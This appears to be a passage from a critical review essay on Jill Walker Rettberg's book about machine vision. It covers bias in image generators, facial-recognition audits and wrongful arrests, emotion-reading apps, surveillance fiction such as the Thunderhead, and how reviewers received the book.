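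Rettberg instead says that normalisation happens because engineers try to avoid overfitting, in which a model gives too much weight to unusual cases. But an overfitted model has learned accidental details of its training pictures and so does badly on new ones. A model can avoid that without leaving out a fifth of the population.

Roos and colleagues tested the effect of settings directly. They trained generators on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds. In one version, 90 per cent of the digits appeared on their assigned colour. The generator paired digits with their assigned colours less often than the training data did when guidance was weak and steps were few, and more often when guidance was strong. They also asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator, for portraits of a lawyer. Changing only the number of steps moved the share of men between 94.9 and 98.7 per cent. So the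 same trained model can weaken or strengthen a bias, and whoever chooses the settings has some control over how far it normalises. This fits Rettberg's view that no machine acts alone better than it fits her statement that all machine learning systems can be called normalising machines.

### What recent image generators produce

The bias in current generators is easy to find. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) asked Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 for a total of 3,200 photorealistic pictures of "a person", "someone", "an individual" and "a human being". Software classified 95.9 per cent of the people in Gemini's pictures and 96.9 per cent of those in GPT's as white.

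The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because people often disagree about who looks white, Latino or Middle Eastern. The software also classified almost the same share of Gemini's and GPT's faces as white, although Gemini's varied more in skin tone. But it classified only 38 of the 3,200 people as Black and six as Asian, and labelling errors are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

The two generators skewed in opposite directions on gender, with Gemini producing women 93.7 per cent of the time and GPT producing men 70.6 per cent of the time. GPT produced almost all men for the prompt "a human being", but nearly three-quarters women for "someone". If generators simply exaggerated whatever is most common on the internet, their results should be more alike. The companies' choices of data and later tuning probably matter, but outsiders cannot see them.

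The secrecy also makes it impossible to say whether these models amplify bias or copy it. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of the field, defines amplification as a shift away from the proportions in the training data, so measuring it requires the data. Even with the data, the comparison can mislead. Roos and colleagues describe earlier research on Stable Diffusion in which much, but not all, of the apparent amplification of gender stereotypes disappeared once the researchers accounted for training captions being more detailed than the test prompts.

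In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) examined a public collection of captioned web pictures. Their software labelled about 200 million people in it, 28 per cent as white and more than half as unclear. The next largest group, Black people, was about a quarter the size of the white group. For some two thousand words, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", the researchers then compared the share of women in the matching web pictures with that in pictures from Stable Diffusion. A straight-line fit to the data predicted 60 to 70 per cent of the gender bias in Stable Diffusion and in versions of CLIP. This is good evidence that the data determines which words lean male or female, but it doesn't show that the model exaggerates these leanings. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't white.

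Rettberg writes that a model trained on internet pictures with English captions will generate terrorists who look Arabic. Girrbach and colleagues found that people whom the software labelled Middle Eastern appeared with crime-related words about three times as often as their share of the dataset would predict. This association is a likely source of such generated images.

Newer models can produce less varied images than older ones. *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* (Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan, 2025) examined generated images of people with stigmatised identities. Stable Diffusion XL, whose images users preferred, produced skin tones that were darker and about 30 per cent less varied than those from earlier versions. A generator can therefore show white people by default and still give darker skin to people with stigmatised identities. "Normalisation"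 describes the first pattern better than the second, which is a stereotype about people outside the norm.

Generated pictures can also end up in the training data of later models, and *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) warns that this can reinforce the imbalance over time. *Debias Anything* (2026) proposes one correction, a component that steers an existing generator towards fairer and more varied pictures without needing labels for race or gender.

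### The average man and 4,063 airmen

Rettberg follows the disability scholar Lennard Davis in tracing the idea of the normal person to the nineteenth century. The English word "normal" took on its present sense only in the 1840s. Around then, the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet plotted the heights of military recruits and found a bell curve, with most men near the middle. He then argued that the average man was the most perfect, in body and in morals. Quetelet calculated his ideal from ordinary people, unlike earlier artists, who had painted Venus as an ideal that no human could reach.

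In 1952 Gilbert Daniels, an engineer with the US Air Force, showed how poorly the average describes individuals. From detailed measurements of 4,063 airmen, he chose ten that matter for making clothes and counted how many men stayed within the middle 30 per cent as he applied each in turn. Roughly average height left 1,055 men, of whom 302 also had an average chest, and 143 of those had an average sleeve length. Two men remained after nine measurements, and neither was average on the tenth.

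Rettberg's conclusion that "we are all outliers" goes too far, because a man can miss the middle band on one measurement by a centimetre without being unusual. The result also mostly follows from arithmetic. If the ten measurements were independent, the expected number of men in the middle on all of them would be about 0.02. But Daniels's practical point still holds. An average height helps a builder decide how tall to make a doorway, while a cockpit designed for a man average in every way would fit nobody.

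In the 1870s the French criminologist Alphonse Bertillon put measurements of the face and body to another use, combining them with a standard photograph that was the origin of the mugshot. Rettberg connects him with physiognomy, the discredited belief that a person's features reveal their character, and argues that today's facial recognition inherits the practice of dividing faces into meaningful parts. She has a strong case against the recent studies that claim to detect criminals from their faces. But identification depends on what makes a face unlike other faces, and Daniels's airmen show why ten measurements can pick out one man among thousands. A program that pulled every face towards the average could not tell travellers apart at a passport gate. Normalisation is mainly a problem in software that sorts people into types or generates pictures of them.

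Rettberg's other nineteenth-century source is Frederick Douglass, who escaped slavery and became a leader of the abolitionist movement. Douglass wrote that white artists could hardly portray Black people without grossly exaggerating their features, because they already had a theory of what those features were. Rettberg uses the passage to show how photography helped spread racist caricatures, but Douglass was writing about artists. He sat for 160 photographs, more than any other American of the time, and used them in his campaign. His complaint applies well to image generators, which also work from a general pattern of what a kind of person looks like.

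### Filters, labels and an app that measures joy

Selfie filters are the least threatening of Rettberg's cases. The software finds the eyes, nose, mouth and chin, much as facial recognition does, and fits an altered image over them. She thinks playing with filters may make people less likely to object to face analysis elsewhere. She also argues that filters which smooth the skin or make a face more symmetrical remind people how they are supposed to look. She cites research on users who found such filters racist or sexualising.

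But no one's friends typically have perfectly smooth skin. A filter like this imposes an ideal that its designers chose, and training it on more representative faces would not remove that ideal. "Normal" can mean common or desirable, and Rettberg often slides from one meaning to the other, as Quetelet did deliberately.

Mushon Zer-Aviv's installation *The Normalizing Machine* shows how people's judgements become a machine's standard. When Rettberg tried it in Bergen, she saw pairs of earlier visitors on a screen and had to choose which person was "more normal". She then had to make the same choice between another visitor and herself. The installation divided the image of her face into eyes, nose and chin and placed them among other people's features, each with a score for normality. The prejudice came from the visitors' choices, and a visitor with an ordinary face could still score badly.

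The labels in CelebA, a dataset of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, include judgements like these. Each photograph has forty true-or-false labels. The first photograph Rettberg looked at showed a woman pouting with her eyes closed, marked true for "Attractive" and "Big_lips" and false for "Male". There is no label for female, so women are identified only as not male. The "Attractive" label doesn't record who found the woman attractive. Rettberg admits that she too wished for simple yes-or-no categories when her own team analysed its database of artworks and stories.

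Rettberg writes that contemporary facial recognition is based on datasets like this, which is only partly true. To recognise individuals, software needs data on which photographs show the same person, and the label "Attractive" doesn't provide that. The label causes harm in programs that classify faces or generate new ones.

For the artwork *Zizi – Queering the Dataset*, Jake Elwes changed the faces in a dataset rather than the labels. Elwes added 1,000 pictures of drag queens and other openly genderqueer people to an existing dataset and trained a model on the result. The model generated new, "queered" faces. The work shows that people can change what a model treats as ordinary, though someone still has to choose which faces to add.

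Rettberg also tried AffdexMe, an app that Affectiva claims can read emotions from the face. It rated her resting face 28 per cent sad. A smile easily scored 100 per cent joy, but as she relaxed it, the score fell to 66 per cent and the reading then switched to disgust. A wrinkled nose also counted as disgust, and the app couldn't distinguish her fake smile from a real one. This was one person's informal trial, but it illustrates how the app may track the corners of a mouth very precisely without detecting how anyone feels. Research that Rettberg cites found no direct correspondence between expressions and emotions.

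The same mistake is more serious when someone acts on the score. Some Chinese schools use such systems to monitor pupils' attention, and parents get a daily report comparing their child with the class average. Some recruiters use them to reject applicants who seem insecure or insincere. Rettberg argues that people who know about the software will adjust their faces to suit it. This form of normalisation is plausible even if the scores are meaningless.

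### The face recognition audits

Rettberg says that Joy Buolamwini's audit of facial recognition systems found them far less likely to identify Black and women's faces correctly. But the audit, published with Timnit Gebru in 2018 as *Gender Shades*, tested whether commercial software correctly classified faces as male or female, not whether it could identify people. According to Balestri's summary, the software was almost always right about lighter-skinned men but wrong about darker-skinned women more than 30 per cent of the time. The companies involved greatly reduced the gap after the audit. Rettberg notes that a second audit found similar biases in systems Buolamwini had not tested before.

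The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, runs the main official tests of identification, which separate two tasks. In one-to-one matching, a program compares a traveller's face with a passport photograph. In one-to-many matching, it searches a whole database for an unknown face, and a false match can lead to a false accusation. When NIST announced its large 2019 study of differences between groups, it reported that some algorithms did not have high false-match rates for particular groups in one-to-many searches, and that the fairest algorithms were also among the most accurate.

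Accuracy has improved a good deal since then. Patrick Grother, who works on the tests at NIST, describes "broad durable gains" in slides that follow one company's algorithms from 2017 to 2026. Grother also warns that old algorithms still in use pose a risk. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a web page that summarises the tests, still tracks how both kinds of error in one-to-one matching vary with age, sex and race. Its table was last updated in March 2025.

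A low error rate can still produce false matches if the database is large. Suppose a program wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. The FBI collection in NIST's 2019 study had 1.6 million mugshots. If the police search a database of that size for someone who isn't in it, they should expect one or two innocent people to match. If the program became ten times more accurate and the database ten times larger, the expected number of false matches would stay the same.

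### Arrests on the strength of a match

In her notes, Rettberg names three men American police wrongly arrested after facial recognition errors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented cases by March 2026, and CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reported over a dozen that June. These counts include only known cases, and calculating an error rate would also require the number of searches the police ran.

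In several of these cases, the police could have caught the mistake with ordinary checks. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when officers detained her for 11 hours over a carjacking, although the footage showed the suspect was not pregnant. US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025 while she was babysitting four children. She spent six months in jail and is now suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*.

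Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. His lawsuit accuses a detective of relying solely on a facial recognition match, though the department's policy allows matches only as leads. In November 2026 a federal judge let the suit go ahead and ruled that the constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reported. Better software should make such arrests rarer for a given number of searches. It may also make officers less inclined to check, so a rule requiring other evidence is worth having even when the software is very good. The mistaken stops in Oak Park also support such a rule, because the cameras there had read the plates correctly.

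Shops can do similar harm without making an arrest. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition to spot shoplifters, and staff searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. False matches were more common in stores serving mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Federal regulators banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. A more accurate system would have spared the girl, and one that worked better across groups would have removed much of the unfairness.

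Greater accuracy would not fix every harm in the chapter. Measuring mouths more precisely will not make a smile proof of joy, and no fact determines whether a face is "Attractive". There is also no correct picture of "a person". An image generator could match the population of the United States or of the world, or it could show every group equally often, and somebody has to choose. Until somebody does, better images may spread the current defaults further, because more people will want to use them.

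The European Union has therefore banned some uses instead of setting an accuracy standard. Since February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, so a school in the EU could not install the classroom monitoring that Rettberg describes. The act also prohibits building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images of faces from the internet or security cameras. It does not ban every emotion-reading app or every police database.

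The ban on face collection addresses a danger that grows as facial recognition improves. Rettberg imagines a dictator who films a crowd during a speech and has the police arrest anyone who smirks. Emotion recognition would wrongly flag many people, but accurate facial recognition would give the police the names and addresses of everyone flagged.

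## Risk, hope and what reviewers said

The dictator Rettberg imagines needs only ordinary software, stored data and police willing to act on it, and most of the other dangers in her book require no more than that. She worries about what companies, schools and governments already do with cameras, and very little about what a more intelligent machine might do by itself.

### Harms from ordinary systems

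Machines can also discriminate in ways much less dramatic than a wrongful arrest. Mark Andrejevic and Neil Selwyn, who wrote a book on facial recognition, use the word "micro-oppressions" for small failures that mostly affect people who already face discrimination. As an example, Rettberg retells Joy Buolamwini's story about the Xbox Kinect, a gesture-controlled gaming system. It recognised a white colleague's face at once but responded to Buolamwini, who is Black, only when she put on a white mask.

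Rettberg gives more space to how cameras remove brief meetings between people. An Australian company received large public grants to take classroom attendance by facial recognition, on the grounds that doing it by hand wasted time. Teachers pointed out they used those minutes to greet each pupil, make eye contact and sense how everyone was feeling. They also had to restart the system when it failed. Some British schools used facial recognition in lunch queues, where the supplier promised an average of five seconds per pupil. Rettberg suggests that the schools could lengthen the lunch break if 25 minutes is too short.

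The classroom is a stronger example than the lunch queue. Pupils in the queue paid by typing a PIN before the cameras came, and returned to PINs after the British data protection regulator criticised the schools, so they can't have lost much conversation. Scott Rettberg also points out in the podcast that some children would rather not have a teacher look them in the eye. The unstaffed shop on Tansøy leaves customers with no shopkeeper to talk to, yet Jill Walker Rettberg counts it among her good examples. She is most concerned about losing such contact where trust is already declining.

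Rettberg's fear of stored data goes back to her schooldays in Bergen, where teachers described their lives under Nazi occupation. In 1942 the occupiers made Norway's Jews, about 2,100 people, register with the police and carry identity papers with a red J. A few months later they deported 773 of them, and 35 survived. The German police also wanted an up-to-date address for every resident of the larger towns, and said openly that this was for "close surveillance of the movements of people in Norway".

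Rettberg concludes that data can make it much easier to set up a dictatorship. However, the last census, from 1930, was out of date, so the occupiers had to compile a new register rather than simply take over a trusted government's files. Oak Park's plate readers, which were already running when the federal government changed, are closer to a new government inheriting a system.

Rettberg says surprisingly little about deepfakes, which are AI-made pictures and videos that falsely show real people. When she began her research, she expected deepfakes, filters and generated images to make people lose trust in pictures. In her conclusion, she reports that people have come to trust many kinds of images more, and cites the popularity of police cameras, doorbell cameras and baby monitors. But sales of home cameras show only that people trust cameras they have installed themselves. Parents who trust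 a baby monitor may still doubt a video of a politician.

### "Firmly fiction"

In her introduction, Rettberg writes that AI "can still only do specific tasks", such as classifying images, playing chess or producing text that resembles human writing. She calls artificial general intelligence, which some people expect, "firmly fiction". She describes it as a system that can do many different tasks, as humans can, and might even be sentient.

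Rettberg's statement about specific tasks is out of date. By late 2026 a single AI model can discuss a photograph, do research and complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The statement was already doubtful in 2023, since two pages later Rettberg describes GPT-4 holding convincing conversations and answering general knowledge questions. Competence at many tasks doesn't show whether an AI is sentient, but her definition combines the two, which makes general ability sound as remote as sentience.

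Most of her argument doesn't depend on advanced AI. The occupiers of Norway didn't need AI, and narrow software is enough to misidentify a suspect or replace a teacher's greeting. Better AI makes some of these dangers worse, because it can interpret far more footage than people have time to watch. But her main example of shared agency is a vacuum cleaner that stops at a hat, whereas a system that plans and carries out a day's work has much more influence on what happens and may do things its owners never intended. An assemblage can include such a machine, but Rettberg doesn't discuss what people should do about one.

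In the podcast, Scott Rettberg suggests that technology billionaires who warn of an AI takeover are thinking more of dystopian stories than of how the systems work. Jill Rettberg agrees that the idea is very old, and mentions Frankenstein and the Greek giant Talos. But an old fear can still be justified. She also uses novels and films throughout her book to think about surveillance before it arrives, so resemblance to science fiction is a poor reason to dismiss a warning.

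### The Thunderhead

Rettberg takes seriously Neal Shusterman's *Arc of the Scythe* (2016–19), a series of novels for teenagers featuring an AI far more capable than any she thought possible. In the novels, humanity has abolished natural death, and an AI called the Thunderhead runs society and watches people through cameras all over the world. People known as Scythes kill others to keep the population down, and the Thunderhead is not allowed to interfere. The corruption in this world comes from the humans.

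The second novel includes the Thunderhead's diary, in which it denies that its constant watching is surveillance, because surveillance implies suspicion and it watches only to be of service. It also compares itself favourably with God, since it has never sent a flood or destroyed a city.

Rettberg sees the same wish for protection in people who buy doorbell cameras, and she feels some of it herself. In Norway she uses her bank ID to access her prescriptions, and at tax time she only has to check figures the authorities have already filled in. She writes that she can "almost see how people might love the Thunderhead". But *Nineteen Eighty-Four* horrified her when she read it at about thirteen. She also suspects that Norwegians trust their government partly because they have tended to ignore harm to minorities.

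The Thunderhead's care leaves people little control over their own lives. Rettberg compares it to a parent, who has to watch a small child closely but should give a teenager more freedom. She finds the Thunderhead loving but rather arrogant, and thinks people in its perfect society have nothing left to fight for. Those who object can move to a region of Texas where private homes have no cameras and people may drive their own cars. But the Thunderhead grants this exception, so people there still depend on its goodwill.

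In the podcast, Scott Rettberg asks about a frail parent of nearly ninety who wants to go on living at home, where a watch or camera could alert the family after a fall. Jill Walker Rettberg has no objection if the parent is happy with this, because "consensual surveillance is fine", but she would object if the camera replaced visits. If consent is the test, the Thunderhead's good intentions are not enough to justify its surveillance. Most people in the novels appreciate its care, but it does not wait for their consent before watching them.

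Rettberg also writes that Amazon is "not that different from Thunderhead", because it collects data through doorbells, speakers, shops, e-readers and delivery vans. Amazon may know nearly as much, but it gathers data for business. The Thunderhead is appealing because it seems to want nothing for itself.

### Tricksters and a rebel

In the podcast, Rettberg tells the myth of Argus, a guard with a hundred eyes who fails when the trickster god Hermes plays lullabies until every eye closes. Her last chapter is about modern versions of the trickster, a weak hero who beats the strong by wit. She compares them to Askeladden, the youngest son in Norwegian folktales, who fools the troll and wins the princess after his older brothers have failed.

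Her favourite example comes from *Dirty Computer*, a science fiction film by the musician Janelle Monáe. A police drone stops a car, scans the eyes of the two people in it and flies off. Two more people then climb out of the boot, laughing. In Cory Doctorow's novel *Little Brother*, a teenager fools school cameras that recognise pupils by their walk. Rettberg contrasts such heroes with the players in the Korean series *Squid Game*, who escape a machine's notice only by obeying its rules. They must stand still whenever a mechanical doll looks at them or be shot.

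Hito Steyerl's video *How Not to be Seen* is a satire about evasion in which a narrator gives increasingly absurd instructions for becoming invisible to cameras. Steyerl took the title from a Monty Python sketch, a mock government film in which people hide from the camera and are shot or blown up when they stand up. Rettberg finds both funny, but the sketch also reminds her that under some regimes being seen can get a person killed.

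Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, is angrier and less playful. She is a hunter forced by the government to fight other young people to the death on television. Rettberg calls her more a rebel than a trickster, although Michael Modarelli includes her among the tricksters in his 2025 review of the book for the journal *PULSE*. Katniss dislikes machines. When she finds a pair of night vision glasses, she realises they would let her kill anyone, but she uses them only to hide. She destroys the arena's artificial sky with an arrow. Later, a holographic map fails to show all the traps, and some of her companions die.

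Rettberg describes Katniss as "uncorrupted by technology", but Katniss's bow is a technology, and the arrow that breaks the sky is electrified. Rettberg herself cites Haraway's view that the opposition between nature and technology is false. The scene is a good example of a human and a technology acting together, and Rettberg's case would have been stronger if she had read it that way.

The watchers in these stories are mostly oppressors, so readers side with whoever escapes. Evasion is less clearly admirable outside fiction. Rettberg mentions research on social media users who got around moderation to discuss eating disorders, and sometimes to promote them. In the podcast she concedes that real resistance of this kind may be found mostly in art projects, though some protesters cover their faces.

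A trick also tends to leave the system in place. The friends in *Dirty Computer* drive away, but the drone can still stop the next car. When a member of the German art collective Peng! obtained a passport with an altered photograph in 2018, the group used it to criticise Europe's borders. Norway now takes passport photographs at the police station, which prevents that trick. By contrast, Oak Park's residents got rid of their cameras through lobbying, committee work and a vote. Rettberg values the tricksters chiefly for the hope and fun they give her.

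### What Rettberg hopes for

Rettberg deliberately titled her conclusion "Hope". In the podcast she says humanities scholars are well trained in criticism and should also look for what is good. The conclusion returns to the three concerns she began with: algorithmic bias, trust in images, and whether technology is taking over how people see. She thinks people are more aware of bias than they were but haven't solved it. She says people and machines share control over how people see. Her phone adjusts the colours of her photographs and picks the moment when everyone's eyes are open, but she still takes the pictures.

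Much of what Rettberg loves about machine vision is part of daily life, including selfie filters, video games, virtual reality, the robot vacuum cleaner and unlocking her phone with her face. Frequent ultrasound scans reassured her during a pregnancy after two miscarriages, and video calls keep her close to relatives far away. She also likes images that help people understand other species and slow changes, such as satellite maps of animal migration and time-lapse films of melting glaciers.

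Rettberg is sceptical of companies that sell emotion recognition to recruiters and of attempts to replace human contact with smart cameras. The rapid spread of smart surveillance worries her deeply, although she was glad when footage helped the police catch her husband's attackers.

Rettberg borrows the political theorist Jane Bennett's idea that fear makes people less political, which suits dictators and monopolies. Bennett wants people to turn their anxiety into anger and sympathy, and Rettberg puts at least as much faith in sympathy as in anger. Oak Park does not fit the idea about fear well, since fear there set off more than three years of political argument.

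At the end of the book, Rettberg has deleted the Neighbors app. She looks through photographs of her children that her phone has sorted by face, and then video-calls her mother. She closes by asking readers, "What kinds of assemblage do you want to participate in?"

### Reviewers and the word "we"

The book reached an audience well beyond media scholars. According to Rettberg's web page for it, Andrew Robinson chose it as one of five "best science picks" in *Nature* in January 2024, and Tam Hanna praised its clear language in the German computer magazine *c't*. In November 2023 she discussed it on BBC Radio 4's *Start the Week* with a biographer of Monet and an artist who works with AI. *Jill Walker Rettberg talking about her new book on the BBC*, a report on the programme by her research centre, the Center for Digital Narrative, highlights her question of whether fear makes people long for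 a "technological saviour". She also talked about the book on podcasts, including in one conversation that, according to AIhub's *The Good Robot podcast* (2024), went from volcanic glass to the edited Mother's Day photograph that Kate Middleton released in March 2024.

Academic reviewers were friendly too, though Modarelli finds the book more of an introduction than a "cutting-edge contribution to the field" and thinks specialists might want more on recent studies of algorithms. That is fair, but he and Drucker are both too generous about Rettberg's comparison between Norway and Chicago. Drucker sums it up as "Same technology, completely different effect", and Modarelli calls the technologies identical, even though he has just listed the sensors and image recognition in Amazon's shops and the minimal monitoring in the Norwegian ones. Drucker also praises Rettberg's technical expertise, and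 neither review mentions the mistakes in her account of machine learning.

Drucker wonders whether Rettberg ends hopefully because she lives in a fairly civil society. Michelsen (2024), in *Who Sees with Machines?*, develops a similar doubt into the most serious criticism of the book. She finds the Oak Park analysis "complex and impressive" and admires the discussion of Richard Mosse's thermal films. But she argues that towards the end, "we" comes to mean people in Rettberg's position, who can decide whether and how to use a technology. Victims of drone strikes and discriminatory facial recognition have no such choice, and not everyone can play the trickster. Michelsen also suspects that selfie filters and hacking games may give people "an illusion of agency" and distract them from the need for real change.

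Rettberg anticipated part of this. In her introduction she admits that a universal "we" can be oppressive, and she asks readers to take hers as an invitation, though they won't always feel included in it. She also mentions assemblages that people choose to enter "or that are thrust upon us". Her closing question leaves out the second kind, such as when a camera reads the plate of a driver passing through Oak Park who never chose it, so Michelsen's criticism of the ending is right.

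Rettberg and her husband, Scott Rettberg, draw different lessons about cameras from the attack on him. In the podcast, he says that she "exploited, or used" the attack in her book. He was frustrated that nobody was watching the platform cameras, and thinks software that recognised the attack and called the police might have helped. She replies that the station needed more staff. Both proposals could be right, but they would lead a town to spend its money differently.

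Michelsen's doubt about play is also partly justified. Deleting Neighbors spares Rettberg the frightening videos but leaves the doorbell cameras in place. Play can still teach people how a system works. When Rettberg pulled faces at an emotion-reading app, she saw how crude its scores were. She could learn that without any power over the company, but she would need some to change how recruiters use such scores.

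### Shared agency and blame

Some readers of Rettberg's draft thought it too centred on humans for a book that rejects the idea that humans are masters of their tools. Rettberg answers that she can't help seeing through human eyes, and that being part of an assemblage doesn't stop her from being herself. Modarelli expects some readers to find this not radical enough, but Michelsen considers the human focus a strength because it holds people accountable for how they develop and use machines.

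If every member of an assemblage has some agency, the people in it could still find it easier to blame the other members. But responsibility requires more than agency, because it normally falls on those who could have known what might go wrong and acted differently. The Kennedy Expressway affects crime in Oak Park, but nobody can hold a road to account, while its designers can at least explain their decisions.

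Tracing an assemblage can help to find who is at fault if agency is kept separate from responsibility. In Oak Park, tracing the assemblage shifts the blame for the mistaken stops from Flock's cameras to the police database the alerts relied on and the officers who acted on them.

Describing agency as shared between a person and a machine is a problem when it leaves out the people who made the machine. In the podcast, Rettberg describes how the sky turned orange during wildfires in California and people's phones corrected it to grey in their photographs. In her terms, each photographer shared agency with a phone, but engineers at the phone companies had decided how the cameras should correct colours. The company bears more of the responsibility for the grey skies because it can change the software on millions of phones, while a photographer can retake or edit one picture.
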